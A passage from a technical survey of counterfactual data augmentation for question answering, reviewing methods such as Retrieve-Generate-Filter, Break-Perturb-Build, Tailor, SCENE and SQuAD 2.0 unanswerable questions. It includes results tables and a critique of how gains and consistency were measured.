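### How the amount of data matters

Natural Questions is large, and extra training data usually matters more where real examples are scarce. Paranjape and colleagues tried adding generated questions for BioASQ. They replaced the general Wikipedia search with one designed for PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, and further trained the question-generating model on the few real BioASQ examples allowed in each test. The reading model had already been trained on Natural Questions.

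| Real examples | Generated examples | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 42.93 | 23.67 |
| 500 | 500 | 41.72 | 23.01 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 45.88 | 25.80 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 44.64 | 26.80 |

Adding 1,000 generated examples to 1,000 real ones raised F1 by 1.7 and EM by 3.1, while adding another 1,000 real examples raised F1 by 3.0 and EM by 2.1. The generated examples therefore helped somewhat less on F1 and somewhat more on EM, but the differences are small enough that a second run could reverse them. The result is encouraging for a hospital or laboratory with a few hundred expert-written questions. However, the experiment had no control with questions from random abstracts, so any additional biomedical questions might have helped as much. The scores are also not comparable with those in the main experiment, which used a different edition of BioASQ.

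When Paranjape and colleagues added three or four times as many generated examples to Natural Questions, the results did not improve further. A plausible reason is that the pipeline first keeps the generated question closest to each original, so any additional questions are more distant. The additional questions also come from the same question generator, which tends to produce common forms of question, and they add more faulty triples.

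### Pairwise consistency

To measure how often a model copes with a small change, Paranjape and colleagues defined pairwise consistency over a set D of test pairs, each made up of an original triple (q, c, a) and a counterfactual triple (q′, c′, a′):

C(D) = E_D[ f(q′, c′) = a′ | f(q, c) = a ]

Here f is the model, and E_D is the average over the pairs in D that satisfy the condition after the bar. The measure is the share of counterfactual questions the model answers correctly, among pairs whose original question it also answers correctly. It excludes pairs where the model fails on the original, because we can learn little about the model's sensitivity to the change between two questions if it fails on both.

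Because the measure ignores those pairs, a worse model can score higher. Suppose a test has 100 pairs. One model gets 80 originals right and also gets the counterfactual right in 48 of those pairs, for a consistency of 60%. Another gets 60 originals right and also gets the counterfactual right in 42 of those pairs, for a consistency of 70%. The second model scores higher even though it gets both questions right in fewer pairs. The stricter contrast-set score of Gardner and colleagues avoids this problem.

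Similarly, in the first version's results, adding questions from original passages lowered accuracy on AdversarialQA from 26.30 to 20.50 EM, while consistency on AdversarialQA pairs rose from 58.47% to 59.27%. On AmbigQA, accuracy fell by 3.1 points and consistency rose by 3.6. A rise in consistency is therefore convincing only if accuracy is maintained, as it was with questions from retrieved passages.

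Paranjape and colleagues tested models on five sets of question pairs. For Quoref, the pairs came from the contrast sets, and for AmbigQA, each pair was two readings of the same ambiguous question. AdversarialQA has no natural pairs, so they matched each of its questions with a randomly chosen question about the same passage. Those two questions may have little in common, so a model could fail the second simply because it was harder.

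The other two sets came from Retrieve-Generate-Filter, one with changed references and the other with changed predicates. Paranjape and colleagues discarded faulty triples by hand until each set had 500 pairs. The table gives the first version's consistency scores in percent, followed by the gain from retrieved-passage questions in each version.

| Test pairs | Original data only | Plus original-passage questions | Plus random-passage questions | Plus retrieved-passage questions | Gain, first version | Gain, final version |
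|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 58.47 | 59.27 | 55.45 | 63.29 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| AmbigQA | 46.67 | 50.23 | 49.06 | 51.61 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Quoref | 39.66 | 42.83 | 41.93 | 46.42 | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| Pipeline, changed reference | 60.23 | 65.14 | 61.31 | 79.43 | 19.2 | 12 to 13 |
| Pipeline, changed predicate | 52.80 | 55.65 | 45.16 | 65.13 | 12.3 | 12 to 13 |

In the final version, the gains on pairs from the pipeline are about three times as large as the best gains on independent pairs. Chance is unlikely to explain a gain of 12 points, because each score has a margin of error of about 5 points if a model answers about 350 of the 500 originals correctly.

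Familiarity is a more serious concern, since the augmented model was trained on 90,000 questions made in the same way as the test. The two controls used the same question generator and gained at most 5 points on these pairs, so familiarity with its phrasing is not enough to explain the augmented model's gain. But the test also shares its search system and its way of choosing answers with the main training set, but not with either control, so those similarities remain a possible cause.

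The low starting scores on the pipeline's pairs are also puzzling. If at least five of the six models in the round-trip check returned the intended answer for 95% of the generated questions, the six must have averaged at least 79%. The unaugmented model had the same architecture and training data, yet it got only 60% and 53% of the hand-cleaned counterfactuals right. Perhaps the models in the check only had to agree with one another and not with the intended answer, which would make the check weaker than its description suggests. Or sorting the questions by type may have picked out unusually hard ones, in which case the gains apply to a difficult minority of the generated questions.

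The independent sets are the better evidence that a model has learned something general, and the final gains on them are modest, at 1.2 points on AdversarialQA, 4.2 on AmbigQA and 4.1 on Quoref. Paranjape and colleagues still describe these gains as "5-7 points". That description matched the first version of the paper, where the gains were 4.8, 4.9 and 6.8, so it seems to be left over from that version.

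Even the smaller gains are uncertain. The final AmbigQA scores match 30 of 58 pairs correct before augmentation and 33 of 59 after. If those are the real counts, the 4.2-point gain comes from about three pairs. The Quoref contrast sets have 700 changed examples. If the model answered half of the originals correctly, each score would have a margin of error of about 5 points, which is larger than the gain. But all three sets improved in both versions, so a small real effect is more likely than none.

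Paranjape and colleagues also measured consistency in the open-domain task, where scores were much lower. Augmentation raised it from 24.58% to 30.95% on changed references, from 12.75% to 17.73% on changed predicates and from 16.58% to 17.66% on AdversarialQA. The largest gain was on AmbigQA, from 13.33% to 28.57%, but those percentages exactly match 2 pairs out of 15 and 4 out of 14, so the test may have been too small to show anything.

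### Training on one type of change

Joshi and He warned in 2021 that training on one narrow kind of edit can make a model worse at handling others. To test whether this applied to question answering, Paranjape and colleagues generated 20 candidates for each original question and trained separate models on changed references and changed predicates. The scores are for pairwise consistency in the first version.

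| Generated triples added | Changed-reference pairs | Changed-predicate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.23 | 52.80 |
| Changed references only | 75.41 | 57.59 |
| Changed predicates only | 70.10 | 65.83 |
| All types | 79.43 | 65.13 |

A model did best on the type of change it had trained on, but it also improved on the other type. Training on changed predicates alone raised consistency on changed references by almost 10 points, and training on changed references alone raised consistency on changed predicates by about 5 points. However, both types came from the same pipeline, and the program that sorted them made mistakes, so the two training sets were probably less distinct than their names suggest.

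Training on all types matched or beat training on the narrower sets, which Paranjape and colleagues take as evidence that variety helps. The comparison is not quite fair, because each narrow set had 52,000 generated triples, while the scores for all types come from the main model, which was trained on 90,000. The main model's 4-point lead on changed references could come from the larger number of examples, and it had no lead on changed predicates.

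They repeated the experiment with edit distance in place of type, this time with 167,000 generated triples in each group:

| Word edits in the training questions | Pairs with 1–4 edits | Pairs with 5–10 edits | Pairs with more than 10 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 71.02 | 67.55 | 64.78 |
| 5–10 | 68.89 | 68.98 | 63.92 |
| More than 10 | 65.78 | 66.33 | 65.33 |
| All distances | 72.34 | 67.82 | 65.12 |

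Close questions were the most useful for training. A model trained on them scored about 5 points higher on close pairs than a model trained on distant questions, and only half a point lower on distant pairs. This supports the decision to keep the closest question for each original. The differences between groups are small in the last two columns, and the faulty triples left in the test sets probably obscure them further. Paranjape and colleagues write that training on all distances "robustly improves consistency", but they give no score on these pairs for a model trained without generated data, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

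## Editing a question step by step with Break, Perturb, Build

In *Break, Perturb, Build*, Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021) chose the kind of change before generating a new question, whereas with Retrieve-Generate-Filter it is known only afterward. Their method keeps the passage and breaks the question into the reasoning steps it requires. It then changes one step by a fixed rule and writes a new question from the result. In many cases the rule also determines the new answer.

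### Reversing a comparison

The simplest rules change a single word. *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering* (Asai and Hajishirzi, 2020) applies them to questions that compare two things. If a passage describes two magazines and a question asks which one Time Inc owns, adding "not" makes the other magazine the answer. Replacing a word with its opposite has the same effect, and annotators wrote 64 pairs of opposites for this purpose, such as "younger" and "older". In HotpotQA, a program finds the two candidate answers by matching names in the question against paragraph titles, then takes the one that was not the old answer as the new answer.

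RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that Asai and Hajishirzi had trained on HotpotQA, gave inconsistent answers to 65.2% of these pairs. Random guessing between the two candidates would give inconsistent answers about half the time, so the model must often have returned the same name for both versions. Adding 3,538 altered questions to the training data reduced the inconsistency rate to 6.3% and raised F1 on ordinary comparison questions from 75.5 to 78.0. The drop in inconsistency is less impressive than it looks, because the same rules presumably produced both the training questions and the test pairs.

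Asai and Hajishirzi also tried paraphrases, which add training data without changing the answers. On WIQA, a dataset about cause and effect, the share of inconsistent answers stayed at about 12% with paraphrases and fell to 6% with questions generated by rules. On QuaRel, which has only about 2,000 training questions, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 83.3% with paraphrases and to 84.5% with reversed questions. Most of the gain on QuaRel could therefore come from having more examples of any kind.

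A further variant added a penalty to the training objective:

L_sym = | log p(a | q, c) − log p(a′ | q′, c) |

The penalty grows when the model assigns a much higher probability to the correct answer for one version of the question than to the correct answer for the other. It didn't help on HotpotQA, where F1 was 76.9 with the penalty and 78.0 without it.

### From a question to its steps and back

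Geva and colleagues wanted to alter questions that take several steps to answer. One of their examples is "How many more native Hindi speakers are there compared to native Kannada speakers?" In slightly expanded wording, it breaks down into five lines, where a number sign refers to the result of an earlier line:

1. find the people whose first language is Hindi
2. find the people whose first language is Kannada
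3. count the people in #1
4. count the people in #2
5. take the difference of #3 and #4

First, a version of BART, a model that turns one text into another, writes the decomposition. It was trained on 23,800 questions paired with their decompositions. A rule then edits the decomposition, here by changing "difference" to "sum". A second BART model, trained on the same pairs in reverse, turns the edited decomposition into a question, here asking how many speakers the two languages have in total. Finally, a program computes the new answer. The rule changes only one word of the decomposition, even though the new question has a different sentence structure.

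Geva and colleagues wrote six rules. The table gives an example of each, with some of the questions shortened.

| Rule | Original question | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Add a yes/no comparison | How many teams did the league start with? | Did the league start with more than two teams? |
| Change the last step | Which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric? | How many years after Hughes-Donahue Gallery was Art Euphoric founded? |
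| Swap addition and subtraction | How many more Hindi speakers are there than Kannada speakers? | How many Hindi and Kannada speakers are there in total? |
| Change "both" to "neither" | Can Stenocereus and Pachypodium both include tree like plants? | Do neither Stenocereus nor Pachypodium include tree like plants? |
| Reverse a comparison | Which group is smaller, people or households? | Which group is larger, people or households? |
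| Remove a step | How many adults live in Cunter, excluding seniors? | How many adults live in Cunter? |

Some edited decompositions are unlike any in the training data of the model that writes the questions. DROP, for instance, has no yes/no questions. Geva and colleagues therefore made 4,315 more training pairs from four crude text patterns. One pattern turned a question about how many interceptions Matt Hasselbeck threw into "If Matt Hasselbeck throw less than 23 interceptions?" A model tested on questions like this may fail partly because the wording is strange.

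### Computing the new answer

Four of the rules can supply an answer directly. When a rule adds a yes/no comparison to a question, the program already has the two numbers to compare. When a rule reverses a comparison, the program picks the other candidate, as Asai and Hajishirzi did. When a rule changes "both" to "neither", an original answer of "yes" becomes "no". If the original answer was "no", one of the two statements could still be true, so the rule supplies no answer. Every answer this rule supplies is therefore "no", which could teach a model the new shortcut of answering "no" whenever a question contains "neither".

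Arithmetic takes a search. Suppose the passage gives 120 Hindi speakers and 45 Kannada speakers, so the old answer is 75. Nothing in the data records which numbers produced the 75, so the program looks through the passage for two numbers x and y that give the old answer a by addition or subtraction, and then applies the opposite operation:

a = x ± y, so a′ = |x ∓ y|

The program finds that 120 − 45 = 75, so the new answer is 120 + 45 = 165. If the passage also contained 50 and 25, two pairs would produce 75, and the program would discard the example. It also discards examples whose old answer is below 10, since the question may have required counting things in the passage rather than arithmetic. A single matching pair can still be a coincidence, for example if the passage spells out one of the true numbers as a word that the program misses.

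When no rule supplies the answer, the program works through the edited steps in order. In the galleries example, a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and on a set of yes/no questions finds the two founding years in the passage, and the program subtracts one from the other. If the model returns a name where the next step needs a number, the program drops the example. With this method, a reading model's mistake can again become the recorded answer. The method produced 5.8% of the answers for DROP and 61.8% of those for HotpotQA.

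### Constraints when the answer is unknown

Sometimes neither route gives an answer, but the rule still limits what the answer can be. A question that begins "how many years after" needs a number, so a model that replies "Art Euphoric" is wrong, whatever the right number is. Other edits require a yes or a no. Swapping addition and subtraction limits the size of the answer, because the difference between two non-negative numbers can't be larger than their sum. The new answer therefore can't be larger than the old one when the edit changes a sum to a difference, or smaller when it changes a difference to a sum.

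Most of the models Geva and colleagues tested handled the type constraints well, though an answer can satisfy a constraint and still be wrong. When a question needed a number, two of the models gave one at least 86% of the time. On the size constraints, UnifiedQA, a T5 model trained on many question answering datasets, met 83% of the upper limits but only 67.4% of the lower limits, which suggests a bias towards small numbers.

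### How many questions the rules reach, and how many are correct

Geva and colleagues ran the method on the development sets of DROP, HotpotQA and IIRC. In IIRC, the first paragraph gives only part of the information needed. The models that write decompositions and questions were not trained on IIRC, so it tests how well the method works on unfamiliar questions.

| Dataset | Original questions with at least one new version | New examples | Examples judged correct, in a sample |
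|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 63.5% | 61,231 | 85% |
| HotpotQA | 70.2% | 8,488 | 89% |
| IIRC | 45.1% | 2,450 | 90.3% |

Three crowdworkers checked each sampled example and decided by majority vote. The noise rates were 10 to 15%, well below the roughly 25% for Retrieve-Generate-Filter, although its researchers judged the examples themselves.

About 92% of the new DROP examples are yes/no comparisons, and 97.2% of those sampled were correct. The sample deliberately included more of the rarer types. After weighting each type by its real frequency, the estimated share of correct examples is about 96% for the whole DROP set, but only about 83% without the yes/no comparisons. The weakest rule on DROP was changing the last step, with 55.1% correct.

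Faulty decompositions explain only some of the errors. Geva and colleagues checked decompositions by hand and found that about 76 to 83% were accurate even among the examples that crowdworkers had rejected. Most of the rejected examples must have gone wrong later, when a model wrote the question or a program computed the answer.

Checking an example took a median of 31 seconds, which Geva and colleagues call roughly ten times faster than writing one by hand, but the speedup depends on the task. Gardner and colleagues reported 10 to 15 minutes per edit for a sentence-parsing task, but their DROP annotators needed only about a minute per example. With three people checking each generated question, a fully checked DROP set might save no labour. Using the examples unchecked or having one person check them does save labour.

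### Which steps the models failed

The tested models date from 2020 and are small by present standards. TASE is a RoBERTa model with separate components for extracting phrases, adding or subtracting numbers, and counting up to nine. READER is based on BERT. The last column gives consistency in Gardner and colleagues' strict sense, which requires a model to answer the original question and every new version correctly.

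| Model and dataset | F1, original questions | F1, new questions | Sets fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASE, DROP | 83.5 | 54.8 | 35.7% |
| READER, HotpotQA | 82.2 | 49.9 | 43.1% |
| TASE, IIRC | 69.9 | 33.7 | 24.3% |

F1 fell by 13 to 36 points for all the models that Geva and colleagues trained on these datasets, including UnifiedQA. They summarise consistency as below 40%, which is true of most of their results, but READER scored slightly above 40% on the full set.

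Faulty examples account for part of the drop in scores. TASE scored 65.9 on new DROP questions that crowdworkers had approved and 57.3 on an unchecked sample with the same mix of rules. Faulty examples therefore explain roughly 9 of the 26 points between its scores on the unchecked sample and the original questions. For READER, they explain less than 4 points of a gap of about 28.

Since each new question comes from a known rule, the scores also show which kind of reasoning fails. TASE lost almost 50 points on DROP questions with a step removed, even though these shorter questions should be easier. A model that can count the adults in Cunter who aren't seniors ought to be able to count the adults. TASE may have reached its original answers without working through the steps, or its training data may have had too few simple questions. READER did well on shortened questions, and Geva and colleagues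 suggest this is because HotpotQA's training data includes some one-step questions.

READER lost 80 to 90 points on yes/no questions, far more than it would have lost by guessing. It nearly always answered these questions with a yes or a no, but gave the wrong one. When the edit swaps "both" and "neither", the likely cause is that the change doesn't affect the model's output, so it answers yes to both versions. This is the overstability that Jia and Liang described.

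A large drop in score can reflect faulty examples rather than a weakness in the model. UnifiedQA's score dropped by about 65 points on DROP questions with a changed last step, but nearly half of those examples were faulty. On the approved examples, scores were higher than on the original questions.

### Training on the edited questions

Geva and colleagues then applied the rules to the training sets. They capped the number of new examples from each rule at 3, 5 or 10% of the original data, so that yes/no comparisons would not dominate. Each cell in the table gives the scores before and after adding the new examples.

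| Model and dataset | F1, original questions | F1, approved new questions | Sets fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASE, DROP | 83.5 → 83.7 | 65.9 → 75.2 | 35.7% → 48.9% |
| READER, HotpotQA | 82.2 → 82.7 | 58.1 → 89.1 | 43.1% → 56.4% |
| TASE, IIRC | 69.9 → 68.8 | 45.0 → 81.1 | 24.3% → 48.2% |

Scores on the original questions barely changed, while those on the new questions rose steeply. These gains are slightly inflated, because Geva and colleagues chose among the three caps using scores on the generated test questions. Consistency rose by only 1 to 4 points for UnifiedQA, which had already been trained on many kinds of question.

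After training, READER and the IIRC model scored higher on the generated questions than on the originals. People wrote the originals, while six rules and one question-generation model produced the others, so the two trained models may have learned patterns specific to the generated questions as well as the reasoning.

A test on questions from another source supports that suspicion. Neither model's score changed noticeably on the DROP contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues wrote by hand, with TASE going from 60.4 to 61.1 F1 and UnifiedQA from 30.0 to 29.6. These sets include reversed meanings and extra reasoning steps, which are close to what the rules produce, so the models should have improved somewhat if they had learned to follow the steps of a question. Retrieve-Generate-Filter's small gain on the Quoref contrast sets was slightly better, but it was uncertain and came from a different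 model and dataset.

### Changes that the rules can't make

A fixed rule can only rearrange what a question already contains. "Who is the captain of the Richmond Football Club?" has a single step, so a rule has nothing to swap, reverse or remove. Geva and colleagues give "Where was Barack Obama born?" as an example of a question their method can't alter. A rule also can't supply outside knowledge, such as the fact that Richmond has a women's team. The rules therefore suit DROP, whose questions involve counting and arithmetic, much better than they would suit Natural Questions.

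Editing rules are more flexible when they can borrow words from the passage. *Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) labels the parts of a sentence by their role, such as who acts, who is acted on, where and when. An editing rule changes a label or the words attached to it, and a T5 model writes a sentence to match. One yes/no question asked whether the comic-book character Deadpool has a child. The program searched the passage for another phrase in the acting role and found "his bride". The new question asked whether his bride has a child, and the answer changed from true to false.

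The weak point here is that the program doesn't compute an answer, so a person has to label each new question. In the Deadpool example, the lines that Ross and colleagues print from the passage mention his daughter by a former girlfriend but not whether the bride has children. "False" is then a guess, and the passage may not contain an answer. Two of the researchers judged that the method produced a usable question for 82 of 100 originals from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. They counted a question as usable if it changed the answer and needed at most minor fixes.

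A T5 model trained on BoolQ scored 83% on the ordinary test and 65% on both Tailor's questions and the versions that Gardner and colleagues wrote by hand, so the automatic test was about as hard as the handwritten one. Ross and colleagues caution against reading much into such scores, since anyone can make a test difficult by aiming it at a known weakness.

They tried training on the edited sentences only for natural language inference. Edited examples amounting to 2% of the training data raised overall accuracy on a test of word-overlap shortcuts from 64.7% to 70.5%. Accuracy rose from 30.5% to 59.7% on pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, but fell from 99.0% to 81.3% on pairs where it does. Some of the improvement came from the model becoming more inclined to answer "does not follow".

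### Tests of large language models

Recent tests of large language models mostly use edits that should not change the answer. The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) describes altering existing benchmarks with rules or templates as a standard approach, but the usual aim is to check whether paraphrases get the same answer. Models can look very consistent by that measure. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), every model scored above 92% for robustness on questions with known answers, and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all since superseded, reached 99.36%.

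Other tests are less reassuring. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which covers models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, average consistency on questions with objective answers was 0.849 across all types of change but only 0.485 when the answer options were reordered. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) varied the strength of the edits to the input. Models changed their answers more often as the edits grew stronger, as they should, but they frequently changed more than 20% of their answers when the edit had zero strength.

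These results don't settle whether the gap that Geva and colleagues measured persists. A model that gave the same answer to every version of a question would be perfectly robust to paraphrase but would fail every contrast set. A model that changes its answer after a strong edit has responded to the edit, but the new answer may still be wrong. A direct test needs altered questions whose new answers are known. Large models have made such material easier to produce. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 small label-changing edits from prompts, without a library of rules, but those edits were for natural language inference, where the prompt fixes the new label in advance. For question answering, the measured drops in performance still come from the small models of 2020 and 2021, and the failures at subtraction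 in particular may be poor evidence about current systems.

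## Making questions that the passage cannot answer

The methods described so far treat a question as faulty if the passage can't answer it, as when a question about Richmond's captain in 1998 is paired with a passage about the current squad. The same question becomes useful if it is labeled "no answer". It then differs by only a few words from a question the passage does answer, and a model has to use those words to distinguish the two. The question doesn't need a new answer, but a person or a program has to confirm that the passage really lacks one.

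### SQuAD 2.0

Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in its passage. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, argued that a model trained on such data only needs to pick the phrase that seems most related to the question, without checking whether the passage supports it.

The usual design of reading models makes the problem worse. The model gives each position in the text a probability of being the start or end of the answer, then returns the most likely phrase. It can decline only by choosing a special marker at the start of the input, and if that marker is never the right choice in training, its probability falls towards zero. In *SCENE*, Fu, Godbole and Jia (2023) trained RoBERTa on the original SQuAD, and it scored 91.5 F1 on answerable questions and 0.0 on unanswerable ones. They also made it decline whenever its confidence fell below a threshold.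 Even the best threshold, chosen using labelled unanswerable questions, cut the score on answerable questions to 40.2, and the model still failed to decline almost a third of the unanswerable ones.

Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 unanswerable questions about SQuAD's paragraphs, then combined them with the existing questions to make SQuAD 2.0. Each new question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act. It doesn't answer "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but a model that looks for the name of a law near "1937" will return the Act. About half of models' wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers the crowdworkers had marked.

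In 2018, the best of three models scored 67.6 F1 on SQuAD 2.0's development set, where people scored 89.0. Rajpurkar and colleagues then replaced the human-written negatives (questions paired with a passage that doesn't answer them) with automatically generated ones, in both training and testing. The best score rose to 83.0 when they paired existing questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and to 89.6 when a program swapped words by Jia and Liang's rules. The human-written questions were therefore harder for the models than either automatic set. By 2023, Fu and colleagues' small RoBERTa model reached 83.2 after training on SQuAD 2.0.

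Writing the questions by hand is expensive. At the pay rate and pace that Rajpurkar and colleagues set, each question cost at least 25 cents, or about $13,000 for the whole dataset. Another subject or language would need a new dataset.

### A missing answer and a false premise

The 1937 treaty may well have had a name that a longer text could give, so the right reply is to say that this passage doesn't give it. But the question "When did Christopher Columbus begin splitting up the large Bronx high schools?" rests on a false premise. No text can truthfully give a date, so the right reply is to correct the assumption. Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023), in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, produced that question by accident when their program swapped one name for another.

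The difference matters most for a system that can search. If the answer is missing from one passage, the system should search for another passage, but more searching won't help with a false premise. SQuAD 2.0 and the generation methods below label both kinds of question "no answer", so a model trained on this data learns when to decline but isn't trained to tell the user why.

### Why easy negatives teach a shortcut

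The easiest negative to make is a random pairing, such as a question about a company's first high-voltage LED with a passage about zinc in ancient India. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension*, point out that a model can reject such a pair by counting shared words. Training on random pairs therefore rewards a new shortcut of declining when the question and passage share few words. This shortcut fails on the treaty question, which takes its main words from the passage. When Fu and colleagues added random pairs to the original SQuAD, RoBERTa declined only 3.4% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions.

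Gautam and colleagues noticed that using rules to swap words for their opposites sometimes produces incoherent questions, which a model might reject for their odd wording without using the passage.

### How SCENE labels its own questions

SCENE uses only the answerable questions in the original SQuAD, about 87,600 of them, and no human-written negatives. It first has to introduce the idea of declining, because a model that never declines can't label anything as unanswerable. Fu and colleagues tried two kinds of simple negative for this:

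- For shuffled negatives, the program exchanges questions among the passages in a training batch.
- For retrieved negatives, it finds the passage most similar in wording to a question, among those that don't contain the answer. A question about an ancient text that mentions zinc oxide might get a passage about zinc oxide as a pigment.

After 100 training steps on simple negatives, the program adds harder ones:

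1. It hides a random share of a question's words, about 29% on average, and BART fills the gaps.
2. The model in training answers both the original question and the altered one, using the same passage.
3. A separate classifier judges whether the altered question is a paraphrase of the original.
4. The program discards the altered question or keeps it with a label, following the rule below.

| Classifier's judgement | The model's two answers | Result |
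|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Different | Discard |
| Either | Same, but wrong for the original | Discard |
| Either | Same, and right for the original | Keep, with that answer as the label |
| Not a paraphrase | Different | Keep, with the model's answer to the altered question as the label |

The method in the last row produces the unanswerable questions. One original question was which state the *American Idol* contestant Chris Daughtry came from. BART added the name Audrina Patridge, which the passage doesn't mention. The model gave no answer, so the label became "no answer". The same method can also produce ordinary counterfactual examples. When BART changed "When did pragmatism arise?" to "Where did pragmatism arise?", the label changed from a period to "Harvard in the 1870s".

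The training objective adds up four losses:

L = L_orig + λ_self · L_self + λ_shuf · L_shuf + λ_retr · L_retr

Each loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The first covers the original questions, and the last two cover the shuffled and retrieved negatives. For the altered questions, the loss over a batch of m examples is

L_self = −(1/m) Σ δ_k · log p(ỹ_k | G(q_k), c_k)

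Here G(q_k) is the altered version of question q_k, c_k is the passage, and ỹ_k is the label the model itself supplied. The factor δ_k is 1 if the program kept the question and 0 if not. Fu and colleagues mostly set each weight λ to 0 or 1. Their preferred version combined retrieved negatives with self-labelled questions and left out the shuffled ones.

### How much of the gap SCENE closes

The table gives F1 on SQuAD 2.0's development set, averaged over three runs. For unanswerable questions, F1 is the share that the model declined to answer.

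| Training data | Answerable | Unanswerable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 91.5 | 0.0 | 45.7 |
| Plus shuffled negatives | 91.3 | 3.4 | 47.3 |
| Plus retrieved negatives | 85.5 | 43.1 | 64.2 |
| Plus retrieved negatives and self-labelled questions | 81.4 | 62.2 | 71.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0, with human-written negatives | 84.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |

SCENE raised the overall score by 26.1 points, closing 69.6% of the 37.5-point gap between training on the original SQuAD and training on SQuAD 2.0. Retrieved negatives alone closed 49% of the gap, so the self-labelled questions account for about 20 percentage points. However, the score on answerable questions fell by 10 points. With human-written negatives, it fell by 7 points, and the model learned to decline far more of the unanswerable questions.

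Self-labelled questions add much less when the test negatives are easier. BoolQ-3L is a set of yes/no questions whose unanswerable cases come from a search for similar passages. Accuracy on it was 77.5% with shuffled negatives alone, and self-labelling raised that to 78.1%.

On ACE-whQA, an out-of-domain test, SCENE averaged 73.1 F1 across answerable and unanswerable questions, weighted equally, against 62.3 for the model trained on SQuAD 2.0. On the answerable questions alone, SCENE scored 61.7 and the SQuAD 2.0 model 78.6, so SCENE's lead comes entirely from declining more often. Training with only shuffled negatives gave an average of 69.7 and an answerable score of 78.0, a balance many users would prefer.

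### When the model confirms its own mistakes

SCENE trains a model on labels that the same model produces. If the model wrongly declines an altered question, the next training step makes it more likely to decline similar ones. The round-trip check can't catch this error because an altered question has no intended answer to compare with. Fu and colleagues also had no human-labelled negatives to test on during training, so they couldn't stop early if the model started to decline too often.

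The rule in the table catches some of these errors. However, when the two answers differ and the classifier detects no paraphrase, the program never checks whether the model answered the original question correctly. A classifier mistake can also let a wrong label through. For example, one original question was "How long did the amendment extend the trade agreements?", and the passage gives the answer, August 1, 1942. BART changed "did" to "will", which doesn't change the answer, but the new question was labeled "no answer". The classifier must have missed the paraphrase, or the program would have discarded the question.

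Such errors did limited damage in practice. When Fu and colleagues removed the filter and kept every label the model supplied, the score fell by 1.9 points on SQuAD 2.0 and by 5.0 on ACE-whQA. They also inspected the questions that SCENE had labelled unanswerable and found that the passage answered 5% of them and that another 15% were badly formed. The label "no answer" may be correct for a badly formed question, but training on such questions can also teach a model to decline because of strange wording.

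The model's labels still worked better than assuming that every edit removes the answer. With that assumption, the SQuAD 2.0 score was 70.5, slightly below SCENE's, but the score on ACE-whQA's answerable questions fell to 27.5. Fu and colleagues suggest that if every altered question is unanswerable, the model may learn to detect the alteration. That could explain some of their results on SQuAD 2.0, but it is less convincing for ACE-whQA, where nobody had altered the questions. A simpler explanation for the drop is that many edited questions are still answerable, and labeling every edited question unanswerable trains the model to decline too often.

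SCENE also makes different kinds of edits than people do. Negations and opposites make up 29% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions but only 4% of SCENE's, because BART rarely fills a blank with "never" or an antonym. This shortage may explain part of the remaining gap.

### Swapping one word or name

Gautam and colleagues showed that a much simpler program can produce useful negatives. It replaces either one word with its opposite from a dictionary or one name with another of the same type from the passage, then labels every resulting question "no answer".

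According to one passage, Bermuda's only indigenous mammals are five species of bats, which also live in the eastern United States. The program takes the original question, "What are the only native mammals found in Bermuda?", and replaces "Bermuda" with "United States". The passage doesn't list the native mammals of the United States, so it can't answer the new question. It still contains "five species of bats", a plausible wrong answer that a model can avoid only by detecting the change of place.

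The same kind of swap can produce a question that the passage still answers. Another passage states that Edvard Grieg, Nikolai Rimsky-Korsakov and Antonín Dvořák drew on the traditional music of their homelands. The original question asks what kind of music Grieg and Dvořák used, and the program replaces Dvořák with Rimsky-Korsakov. Because the sentence applies to all three composers, the answer is still "traditional music", but the program labels the question unanswerable.

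Three annotators found that the passage answered 22% of the swapped questions, so these had been wrongly labelled unanswerable. They also judged 17% of SQuAD 2.0's human-written negatives to be answerable, whereas Rajpurkar and colleagues had put that figure at 7%. Judgements of what a passage answers vary, so noise rates from different studies are not strictly comparable.

Gautam and colleagues added the swapped questions to SQuAD 2.0, which already had human-written negatives, and trained BERT-large:

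| Questions added to SQuAD 2.0 | F1 | Share of added questions that were answerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | – |
| From the trained generator of Zhu and colleagues | 81.0 | 44% |
| From CRQDA, the best earlier method | 82.0 | 9% |
| Opposites swapped | 82.4 | 22% for both kinds of swap together |
| Names swapped | 83.6 | 22% for both kinds of swap together |

Swapping names beat CRQDA by 1.6 points. Zhu and colleagues had reported that their own generator improved BERT-large by 1.7 points, but Gautam and colleagues found no gain when they used the generator's published questions. CRQDA had the fewest wrong labels, but many of its questions were barely readable, such as "What are the only native mammals are found in?What?" Correct labels evidently help little if a model can recognise unanswerable questions by their broken grammar.

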